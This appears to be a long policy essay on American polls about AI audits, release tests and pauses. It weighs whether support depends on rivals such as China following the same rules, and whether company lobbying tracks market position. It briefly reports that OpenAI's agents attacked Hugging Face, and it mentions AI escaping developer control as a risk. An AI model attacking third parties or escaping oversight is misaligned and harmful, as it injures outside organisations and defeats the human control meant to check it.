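Most of these polls are about "rules" or "safety" in general. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults specifically about audits, in a survey from 30 July to 7 August 2025. The proposal was to let the government audit AI programs already in use "that make decisions which have significant impacts on people's lives", or hire independent auditors to do so. The auditors would check for bias, security weaknesses and breaches of regulations, and the company would have to fix any problems they found.

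In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 78% favoured the proposal, including 82% of Republicans, 78% of Democrats and 65% of independents. Support was 72% in the most Republican states and 83% in the most Democratic ones, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Nearly the same share, 79%, favoured requiring new programs of this kind to pass tests before general use.

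Unlike in an ordinary poll, respondents read five arguments for release tests and five against, and rated how convincing each one was, before answering the question on the tests. Sixty percent found the opposing argument that trying to anticipate every harm would slow development, raise prices and hurt innovation convincing, but most respondents still favoured the tests. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concluded in its release that the public was wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary" of AI without constraints.

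The audit question came after this debate and had no arguments of its own. It also offered no "not sure" answer, which tends to raise the percentages on both sides. If the 18% who were unsure about government testing in AIPI's survey had split like everyone else, support would have been 72% instead of 59%, not far below Maryland's 78%.

A more serious gap for the question of who is ahead is that none of the survey's arguments against release tests mentioned China or the American lead. The programme left this out although it had experts from both sides review the arguments and aimed to present the strongest ones, and although the White House had just made dominance in AI the main reason to avoid regulation. The survey shows that support for audits can withstand worries about cost, bureaucracy and innovation, but it didn't test worries about losing the lead to China.

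The audits also differ from those now under discussion for the most advanced models. Maryland's examples were programs that decide who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage, where the danger is unfair treatment and the benefit of an audit is easy to imagine. An auditor of a frontier developer would look for risks such as a model helping with cyberattacks, and would examine the systems on which the American lead depends. People might support audits of lending software regardless of which country leads, but still worry about delaying a model that competes with China's best.

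### What a sponsor changes

AIPI wants more caution, while industry groups want fewer and more uniform rules. TechNet (2025), a network of technology chief executives, publicised a poll of 2,065 registered voters that the polling company Morning Consult conducted for it on 3 and 4 June 2025. The main findings were that 70% were concerned that China could win the AI race, and that 76% preferred a single national policy on AI development, while 24% wanted states to set their own.

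TechNet asked people to choose between national and state AI policy, and 76% chose national policy. AIPI offered more answers, including one for the period before any national policy exists. Half of its respondents wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, another 20% would let states set their own rules, and only 16% would bar states from regulating it. The two results may be compatible, because a voter who wants states to act now and Congress to take over later could belong to both TechNet's 76% and AIPI's 50%.

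TechNet's respondents also gave their preference "after learning about AI development laws", according to its summary. Such information can help people answer an unfamiliar question, but the sponsor chooses it. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a repeat in November 2025, found that 69% of 1,978 registered voters were concerned about other countries moving faster on AI. This figure does not contradict AIPI's majority for safety review, because it measures only worry about rivals.

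Sponsors can also influence which results readers notice. AIPI's report calls differences between the parties "negligible" and puts the widest gap at 11 points, on export controls. Its full results contain wider gaps. On the question that mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose safety review, a gap of 12 points. When AIPI asked respondents to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points.

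The Annenberg Public Policy Center, an academic institute with no obvious stake in the outcome, found a wider divide. In February and March 2026 it asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Overall, 65% said too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Only 7% of Republicans said too much, but 39% said about the right amount. People who are content with current regulation can still choose "guardrails" over "no regulation" in an AIPI poll, so a large majority for guardrails does not always mean a demand for new rules.

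Sponsorship does not explain the majorities, however. The Special Competitive Studies Project exists to strengthen America's position in technology, and its survey with Gallup produced the most lopsided result. Fox News, whose audience leans Republican, also found a large majority in favor of care. In 2023, AIPI had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were close. That is evidence that AIPI's sample was sound, but it does not show whether the questions were slanted, since YouGov used the same wording.

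### Whether a survey answer costs anything

Critics can object that it is easy to give up the lead in a survey. Respondents lose no job or military protection by ticking a box, and "strict rules to make AI safe and fair" is an appealing option. Similarly, economists have found that many people say they would pay more for something than they actually would.

The objection also applies to the evidence that Americans want to win the AI race, because respondents give up nothing by telling RAND that American leadership in AI is critical, or TechNet that a Chinese victory would be worrying. If such answers are worthless, so is that evidence. A forced-choice question at least makes people reject either safeguards or the lead.

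Public opinion affects legislation through elections and politicians' expectations of them, not through individual purchases, so it matters more whether support for an AI law would last through a campaign against it. The Maryland survey suggests that support could withstand arguments about innovation. Arguments about China may be more effective. America's New Majority Project found that support for the fastest possible development rose by 14 points after people considered a Chinese lead, though half still preferred limits.

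The objection is most persuasive about how much the public would give up for safeguards. Gallup's respondents accepted that AI would develop "more slowly", and Change Research's accepted that the country might lose its lead. Neither pollster specified how much slower development would be, how likely the loss was or what China would do with the lead. Some respondents probably imagined a delay of a few weeks, and others may not have believed that safeguards would slow development or threaten the lead at all. A majority that would accept a short delay but refuse a long one could have produced the same results.

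High levels of support also don't show that people would put much effort into getting audits. Voters seem to care about regulation in general. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which nearly eight in ten called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But when Narrative Strategies asked what would do most to build confidence that major organisations were using AI responsibly, and allowed up to two answers, only 18% chose independent reviews or audits. More chose human review of important decisions (29%) or clear government rules for sensitive uses (24%). A politician who dropped an audit requirement to protect the lead might therefore go against most voters' wishes but lose few votes.

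## The view that rivals must be bound by the same rules

A voter who rejects strict AI rules because they might give China the lead may be objecting to her country accepting limits that China escapes, and may not care much about being first. On this view, support for oversight depends more on whether rivals are bound by the same rules than on who is ahead.

The US Senate took this position on climate change in 1997. In the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, it said the United States should not sign any agreement to limit greenhouse gas emissions unless the agreement also set specific commitments for developing countries over the same period. President George W. Bush later criticised the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, partly because it required too little of those countries. Neither objection depended on which country had the larger economy.

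Part of the view's appeal is fairness, since a country that avoids the limits benefits from other countries' caution without sharing the burden. The other part is that a limit on one country may achieve little. If the danger is an AI system that escapes its developer's control, a pause in California would not protect anyone from a system built in Hangzhou. This second reason applies more to pauses and compute limits than to audits, because an audit that finds a flaw in an American model protects the people who use it whatever China does.

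### What verification changes

A payoff table can illustrate the fear of being held back alone. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
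| The US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best when both show restraint. But a country that shows restraint alone gets 0, because it loses ground to a rival that may still cause the accident the restraint was meant to prevent. If the United States expects China to race, it does better by racing too, since it gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for China, so the two countries can end up racing even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

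The American choice depends on how likely China is to restrain. If that probability is p, the average payoffs are:

value of restraining = 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

value of racing = 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above two-thirds. An American who thought China had an even chance of keeping its word would choose to race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and restraint has one of 2, although she would prefer both countries to restrain themselves. Few Americans seem to trust China enough to choose restraint. Only 4% told America's New Majority Project that they had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply.

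Verification reduces the trust needed. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a country that secretly races, early enough for the other country to resume racing before it loses ground. If they catch it, both countries get 2, as in an open race. Restraining while the rival races is then worth 1 on average, halfway between 0 and 2, and racing while the rival restrains is worth 2.5. The United States should now restrain if it thinks China is more than 40% likely to do so. If inspectors catch 90% of violations, the threshold falls to about 10%.

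Someone who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything would put a higher value on racing alone. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A promise is then useless without enforcement, because each country would break it even if it were certain the other would keep it. The same inspectors would help here, because with a 50% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.5 on average, less than the 4 each country gets if both keep the agreement.

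All of this assumes that inspectors detect violations in time. If they discover a secret training run only after the model is finished, the other country cannot recover the months it has lost.

A lead can partly replace trust, because it might raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 2. The leading country would then lose nothing by restraining first. People who wanted only to avoid being exploited would therefore support more limits when their country was ahead, and this would appear in a survey as an effect of rank. To separate the effect of rank from that of the rival's compliance, researchers would have to vary both. Few Americans may feel that their country has such a lead, since only 12% told Pew Research Center that it was more advanced than China.

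### Evidence from climate policy

Researchers have studied reciprocity most closely in climate policy, where a country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefits with everyone. Cherry, McEvoy and Sælen note that laboratory games about shared goods suggest most people contribute more when others do, although some never contribute.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) analysed a 2009 German Marshall Fund survey of the United States and 12 European countries. Respondents chose whether their side should do as much as it could to fight climate change, "even if others do less", or only as much as other countries did. On average, 79% wanted their side to do as much as it could regardless, compared with 76% in the United States.

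Tingley and Tomz also used a World Bank poll in 16 countries. Respondents said whether their country should limit its emissions if other countries reached an agreement, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if they did not. On average, 86% wanted action in both cases, and 8% wanted it only if others agreed to act. In the United States the figures were 73% and 12%, and in China they were 96% and 2%.

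These majorities are strong evidence against the idea that most people insist on reciprocity. In every country in the World Bank poll, people who expected higher energy prices were at least as willing to act regardless of others as people who did not, which counts against the objection that people assumed action would be free.

Mentioning China did not change the result either. In nine surveys between 2002 and 2013, researchers offered Americans the option of having the United States cut emissions only if industrialised countries and developing ones, such as China, India and Brazil, did the same. Among people with an opinion, an average of 9% chose it, while 80% wanted the country to cut its emissions whatever others did. The Senate's 1997 condition therefore had little public support in those years.

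Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 American adults what the United States should do in five situations, which ranged from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored each answer from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average score was 53 when other countries did not change their use, 64 when they reduced it slightly and above 70 when they reduced it a lot. So on average, Americans wanted their country to do more when others did more, but their support for cuts did not fall when other countries increased their use.

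Respondents differed in ways the averages don't show. Of the 708 respondents, 55% gave the same answer in all five situations and 23% consistently wanted the United States to follow other countries. Another 5% consistently wanted it to do the opposite, often to make up for what others failed to do. Democrats were overrepresented, at 53% of the sample, but the results for Republicans were similar, with 53% giving the same answer throughout and 28% consistently wanting the country to follow others.

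Respondents wanted to punish countries that broke their word, but few wanted the United States to abandon its own efforts. They read about a country that had said it would use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Only 3% thought the United States should use more in response, while 37% wanted to cut off trade. When the country had promised the reduction in a treaty, support for cutting off trade rose to 51%. If people think about AI the same way, they might support sanctions or chip controls after a Chinese violation and still want to keep audits of American developers.

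### When other countries' participation matters

Other experiments have found that participation matters more. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, ran a conjoint experiment with 8,500 adults in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of climate agreements that differed at random in cost, membership and enforcement. Increasing the number of member countries from 20 to 80 made people 9 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement, and increasing it to 160 made them 15 points more likely. Doubling the cost from 0.5% to 1% of national income, or about $107 a month for an American household, made them 10 points less likely to choose it.

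Bechtel and Scheve found signs that people care about both fairness and results. Before the main questions, respondents played a game in which they could share a gift card with a stranger. Those whose generosity depended more on the stranger's were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement. Participation also mattered more to people who strongly supported climate cooperation, perhaps because they wanted the agreement to work. Membership of 160 countries added 20 points among these supporters, compared with 9 points among other respondents.

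People also preferred an agreement monitored by an independent commission to one in which governments monitored themselves. Heavy penalties for countries that missed their targets reduced support.

The conjoint results contradict those of Tingley and Tomz less than they might seem to. Someone who would accept an agreement among 20 countries can still prefer one among 160. Choosing between two agreements reveals that preference but not whether the person would refuse to act with fewer partners.

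Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tested this more directly. In April 2019 they asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom whether they approved of their country introducing a carbon tax. Approval was 53% if their country acted alone and 59% if other major economies did the same. Most supporters therefore did not need other countries to join, but the six-point increase turned a statistical tie into a clear majority.

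The same experiment suggests that people want partners partly because they expect better results. The participation of other countries made almost no difference to approval among respondents who read that experts thought the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging effects of climate change. It raised approval from 57% to 62% among those who read that the tax would prevent most of them. If people wanted partners only for the sake of fairness, participation should have raised approval even when they expected little from the tax.

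Another result is hard to explain as a demand for equal sacrifice. In a separate experiment that also included Americans, Bechtel and colleagues varied the cost of climate policy at home and in other major economies. People liked a policy less when it cost foreign households more, although costs at home had about three times as large an effect. People who wanted other countries to pay their share should have been more willing to see them pay.

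Promising to act only if others do may also be a poor way to persuade them. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges by one country's government increased support for ambitious climate action among people elsewhere. An American offer to limit AI only if China did the same might fail to persuade the Chinese public, though pledges about AI may not work like pledges about emissions.

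Climate is an imperfect comparison for AI because a country that cuts its emissions alone still slows global warming a little, whereas one that limits its computing power alone could give a rival a military advantage. Climate surveys may therefore underestimate how much people would insist on rivals following the same rules for AI.

### Evidence from the US–China trade war

Trade is a closer comparison in that it involves the same two rivals. In April and May 2023, researchers ran parallel experiments with 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens. Participants read about a future trade war in which one country removed tariffs on $100 billion worth of the other's goods. The other country then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion worth of goods, or did nothing. Participants said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

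The table shows how many approved when their own country had made the first move.

| Tariffs the rival removed in return | Americans who approved | Chinese who approved |
|---|---|---|
| On $150 billion of goods | 77% | 76% |
| On $100 billion of goods | 79% | 76% |
| On $50 billion of goods | 63% | 67% |
| None | 60% | 63% |

Both publics cared whether the rival matched their country's concession. When the rival did nothing, approval was 19 points lower among Americans and 13 points lower among Chinese respondents than when it gave the same amount. Approval was hardly higher when the rival gave half as much than when it gave nothing, which suggests that a token Chinese limit on AI might do little to reassure Americans. But most people in both countries approved of their government's first move even when the rival gave nothing back.

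The results also count against the relative-gains argument. When China moved first, 72% of Americans approved of their government giving the same in return, but only 45% approved of it giving nothing, even though that would have left the United States with the larger gain. Americans also did not approve more when China gave back more than it had received.

Americans do care about relative gains, however. In August 2018 researchers asked 850 Americans about removing import limits in a way that would benefit both countries. Telling them that the other country would gain more lowered their support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when that country was China, and by 0.29 points when it was unnamed. So people may be warier of an unequal bargain with a rival than their general liking for reciprocity suggests. Unilateral tariff cuts are also easier to justify than unilateral AI limits, because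 a country that cuts its own tariffs can still benefit from cheaper imports.

### Public support for AI treaties

The University of Maryland survey that asked about audits also asked whether the United States should work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. An international agency would enforce the ban. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74% were in favour, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Overall support had been 81% in March 2024.

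The debate about weapons included the worry about rivals, unlike the debate about release tests. Respondents read that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies that chose to use such weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% to 81% found the arguments for it convincing.

The survey did not ask whether the United States should give up these weapons if other countries kept them, so the 74% includes both people who would accept a ban only if it bound everyone and people who would accept it anyway. Support for audits of American AI programs was slightly higher, at 78%, and that proposal did not require foreign companies to accept the same audits. The two proposals are too different to draw much from the gap, but most people supported oversight at home without a treaty.

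For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between proposed international AI agreements that varied in the number of participating countries (from 40 to 160), who led the drafting, how strongly the agreement would be enforced and which risks it covered. Broad participation had the strongest effect on their choices. Respondents also favoured some forms of enforcement and preferred the United Nations to lead.

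This fits the climate findings, but it shows only that people like broad agreements more than narrow ones. Gallego and colleagues did not offer a national law as an alternative, so an American could prefer a treaty with 160 members to one with 40 and still be content with a law that applied only at home. When Lundgren and Tallberg offered a choice between national and international rules, Americans had no clear preference.

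The number of countries in a treaty is also a poor measure of whether it binds rivals. A treaty with 160 countries could leave out China, while one between only the United States and China would cover the two leading AI powers. An American who worries about being held back alone might find the smaller treaty much more reassuring.

Polls about pausing AI development do not settle the question either. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, 64% of American adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 1,509 adults, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it.

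Verasight's question did not say which countries would pause, so people could have given the same answer for different reasons. If most had a worldwide pause in mind, the 67% would measure support for shared restraint. If they were thinking of American companies alone, it would be strong evidence that people do not insist on reciprocity. A split-sample experiment that described the pause with and without China would show how much this matters.

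Support for a pause also falls when people can choose something milder. In autumn 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% of Americans wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, while 47% wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the same poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China, so at least 46% must have held that view and also wanted a pause or slowdown. A limit that also bound China would make those wishes easier to reconcile, but the pollsters did not ask whether people would require one.

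The few experiments directly about cooperation between the United States and China on AI are very small. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one with 42 participants, and two others had 39 and 40. None is large enough to show how the wider public would react.

The Change Research poll that Swartz reports is more direct evidence that many Americans would accept limits that rivals don't share, because most voters chose stricter rules even at the risk of a Chinese lead. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, expressed a similar view to the Los Angeles Times, objecting to the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Voters who would accept rules for the United States alone might still prefer that China had to follow them too, and opponents might find it harder to win those voters over if it did.

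## The view that companies back rules that suit their market position

A company that backs a law requiring audits or tests will have to pay for them, and so will its competitors. One explanation of company positions is therefore that a company supports a rule when the rule would hurt its competitors more than it would hurt the company itself. David Sacks suggested something similar when he said that Amodei's proposal smacked of regulatory capture. If he is right, a company's support for oversight should change with its market position, even if its executives always give safety as the reason.

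Market position includes rank, but also revenue, products and the safety work a company has already paid for, so the company with the best model may not be the one that can comply with a rule most cheaply.

### How a costly rule can be profitable

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a dominant company can profit by making its competitors less efficient. A company that cuts prices to ruin a rival loses money first and may never recover it. If it raises the rival's costs instead, the rival soon produces less, and the dominant company can immediately charge more or sell more. Salop and Scheffman listed government regulation among the ways to do this, and noted that a compulsory product standard might shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company.

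A rule that also raises the dominant company's own costs can still pay. The condition, in words, is:

rise in the market price > rise in the dominant company's own cost per unit

Suppose a rule raises competitors' costs by $4 per unit, and the market price rises by half that, or $2. The dominant company gains if the rule raises its own costs by less than $2 per unit. It gains less when customers can easily do without the product, because the price then hardly rises.

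The same reasoning helps explain why some companies lobby for climate laws. In 2009 the aluminium producer Alcoa supported a US bill to cap carbon emissions, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. In a simple model of such a rivalry, two companies sell the same product, and regulation adds a different amount to each one's cost per unit. Each company's profit is:

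profit = (market size − 2 × own added cost + rival's added cost)² ÷ 9

Suppose the market size is 12. Without regulation, each company earns 12² ÷ 9 = 16. A law that adds 1 to the first company's costs and 3 to the second's raises the first company's profit to 13² ÷ 9, or about 18.8, and cuts the second's to 7² ÷ 9, or about 5.4. If the law adds 2 to the first company's costs instead of 1, its profit falls to 11² ÷ 9, or about 13.4, even though its added cost is still lower than its rival's. In this model, a company gains from a law only if its added cost is less than half its rival's.

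Lobbying on the 2009 bill fits the model. Among 8,216 publicly traded American companies, those with more competitors in coal-dependent areas were more likely to lobby for the bill. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' exposure was associated with a likelihood of supportive lobbying about 70% above the average rate. This is only a correlation, but individual cases show the same pattern. The energy company Xcel opposed a renewable-energy requirement in Colorado in 2004, discovered that it was a greater burden on competitors with older gas plants, and joined a campaign for a stricter requirement in 2007.

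Companies are less likely to support a law for this reason when foreign competitors are exempt from it. With two domestic companies and no foreign ones, the first company benefits from the law only if its added cost is less than half its rival's. If two exempt foreign companies also sell in the market, its added cost must be less than a quarter of its domestic rival's. A self-interested American developer should therefore be less willing to accept rules when Chinese companies are strong competitors and don't have to follow them. Even if it cared only about profit, it would appear to be asking for reciprocity.

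### What an audit costs large and small developers

AI rules could favour large companies because some compliance costs are the same for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that an annual audit and the staff to prepare for it cost every developer $30 million. That is about 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year and 30% for one that takes in $100 million. The smaller company might have to abandon its most ambitious models. Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, found that when regulatory costs rose in American industries between 1970 and 2018, sales and profitability fell at small companies and rose at large ones.

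Illinois lawmakers addressed this problem with an exemption. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, the law will require an annual independent audit only of developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law also applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company with $100 million in revenue would not need an audit, but a small laboratory that belongs to a large company would, because the text before the Illinois General Assembly counts affiliates' revenue.

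The exemption protects start-ups but not every challenger. For a company just above the threshold, $30 million is about 6% of revenue, roughly 130 times the share that the company with $65 billion in revenue would pay. But the closest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic include Google and Meta, which both have more revenue than either. Google and Meta could bear a fixed fee more easily, so it would do little to hold them back.

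A fixed fee also differs from the costs in the climate model because it does not make each extra sale more expensive. It helps a leading company mainly if it drives competitors out or keeps new ones from entering. Delays could help the leader more. A rule that held back every new model for three months would protect the best model already on the market, so its developer has a more plausible selfish reason to support release rules than to support audits. The developer's own next model would have to wait too, so the advantage would last only while customers were satisfied with the current one.

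SB 315 requires fairly little of a large developer. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework. A company that already has a framework and a team to carry it out has less left to do. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is a tenth of the hypothetical compliance cost and about 0.005% of $65 billion. A company's support for this law is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a heavier burden.

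### Public positions and the capabilities record

If support for oversight depended only on rank, the company with the best model should take consistently different positions from the others. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is a rough measure of which company led. OpenAI held the record with GPT-4 in March 2023, o1 in December 2024, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Other companies may have led at times between those dates, so several entries in the table are "unclear".

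The measures in the table differ in strength. California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing of powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The state's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act focus on disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models can choose to follow the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 813 would let California designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors.

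| Company | Date | Measure | Position | Held the index record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Federal licensing, testing and audits | Proposed them | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | California SB 1047 | Opposed | Unclear |
| xAI | August 2024 | California SB 1047 | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported it | No |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Federal regulation in general | Wanted rules that would not slow it down | Probably |
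| Meta | July 2025 | EU code of practice | Refused to sign | No |
| xAI | July 2025 | EU code of practice | Agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter | Unclear |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | EU code of practice | Said it intended to sign | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | California safety rules, with SB 53 pending | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | Yes |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | California SB 53 | Supported | No |
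| OpenAI | By July 2026 | New York RAISE Act | Supported | Unclear |
| OpenAI | By July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Supported | Unclear |
| Anthropic | By July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Supported | Unclear |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Supported | Yes |

OpenAI was sometimes supportive of outside oversight and sometimes wary of it while it held the record. The companies that did not hold the record also disagreed. Musk and Anthropic supported California bills, while Meta refused to sign the European code. The measures differ too much for the table to rule out an effect of rank, but it shows no simple division between a leader that wants rules and followers that do not.

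OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 as it went through the Illinois legislature, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the House unanimously. But in April 2026 they had taken opposite sides on another Illinois bill, SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed that bill, which would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A company could sensibly support both bills, because an annual audit has a small, predictable cost, whereas a lawsuit after a disaster could cost billions.

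Public statements also leave out much of the lobbying. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, which was dropped after months of negotiations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says industry heavily influenced those negotiations, but the final law does not show which companies wanted the change. OpenAI now supports the act and independent audits, but its support for the finished law is weak evidence of what it wanted during the negotiations.

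WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the trade group Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon among its partners, pushed back against SB 315. Companies can use such a group to resist a bill without taking a position under their own names. But they may also disagree with the group on a particular bill, so its position on SB 315 does not prove what Google or Amazon wanted.

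### How OpenAI's position changed

In May 2023, Altman asked senators for fairly demanding oversight. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he suggested licensing or registration for models above a certain level of sophistication, along with internal and external testing before release. He also told Senator John Kennedy that he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the regulator to check whether a model met safety standards. According to GeekWire (2023), he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

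Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required some of the testing Altman had described. In its letter, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported federal regulation that "ensures that the U.S. maintains its lead in AI development". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive away talent (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced the bill, replied that the company had not criticised a single provision. A developer can reasonably prefer one national rule to many state ones, but if it doesn't object to a bill's content, it is hard to tell whether it wants to delay regulation or disagrees about who should regulate.

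Altman's request to the Senate in May 2025 for regulation "that does not slow us down" was much less specific than his 2023 proposals. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He told Newsom that OpenAI had committed to working with the federal agency and intended to sign the code, so his proposal would have added little or nothing to the company's obligations. Meta, which had refused to sign the code, would have needed a federal agreement or would have had to meet California's requirements directly.

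This unequal burden fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but it does not prove that OpenAI wanted to harm Meta. A wish to avoid duplicate paperwork would also explain the request. Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers, but a company trying to shut out new competitors would have wanted the rules to cover them.

By July 2026, OpenAI was asking for more oversight. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called independent audits an essential part of state laws and urged other states to copy California, New York and Illinois. He called this "reverse federalism" because similar state laws could become a national standard before Congress passed one. He still warned against a patchwork of rules, and wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models.

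In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the California bills it was now endorsing, and said it had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities". The bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence only whether Newsom signed them. AB 1405 also places its main duties on auditors, so it is easy for a developer to support.

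OpenAI held the index record in May 2023, August 2025 and September 2026. It probably also held the record in May 2025, though another company might have led briefly between o1's record and GPT-5's. Its rank alone therefore cannot explain why it wanted licensing in 2023, lighter rules in 2025 and compulsory national rules in 2026.

The size of OpenAI's lead might explain more. GPT-4 had few close competitors in May 2023, but by early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which alarmed many American politicians. If OpenAI felt less secure, it could have become less willing to accept delay. This would explain 2026 as well only if OpenAI felt secure again by September, and holding the record does not show that it did.

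Politics and events changed too. Altman first testified under President Biden, then again under an administration that wanted to remove regulation. By the time of Lehane's September post, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave the company a strong reason to reassure the public. The attack may also have convinced its executives that the danger was greater than they had thought. These explanations are compatible with each other and with Lehane's own account.

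### Followers that disagree: Meta and xAI

Meta comes closer to fitting the prediction that a company that is behind will reject rules that could slow it down. When it refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. In the same year, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements urging the United States to protect its "competitive edge" over China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The group's chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Meta also set up two super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to support its preferred AI policies.

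But Meta's business gives it reasons to resist oversight that are unrelated to its rank. At the time, it released its main models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot easily withdraw or monitor a model once other people have copies. Rules that hold a developer responsible for later misuse would therefore be harder for Meta to follow than for OpenAI, which mostly sells access to models on its own servers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also cited competition with China to argue against privacy rules in 2018, well before the present race to build the most advanced models.

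xAI was behind as well when Musk supported SB 1047, but he took the opposite side from Meta. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, so his support may have been sincere. He was also suing OpenAI, and a law that imposed testing on the leading laboratories could have helped a company that was trying to catch up. A year later xAI accepted the safety and security chapter of the EU code but rejected the rest as harmful to innovation. That choice fits a particular concern about safety better than a general wish to slow its competitors, since the chapter applied to xAI's own models.

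### China as an argument against regulation

Some critics think that companies care less about the details of a rule than about avoiding rules altogether, and that they cite competition from China to do so. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces this argument through disputes over competition law. In 2018 a photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple claimed that new competition bills would threaten national security. Former defence officials then made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. Meanwhile, China was enforcing its own competition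 rules more strictly against companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

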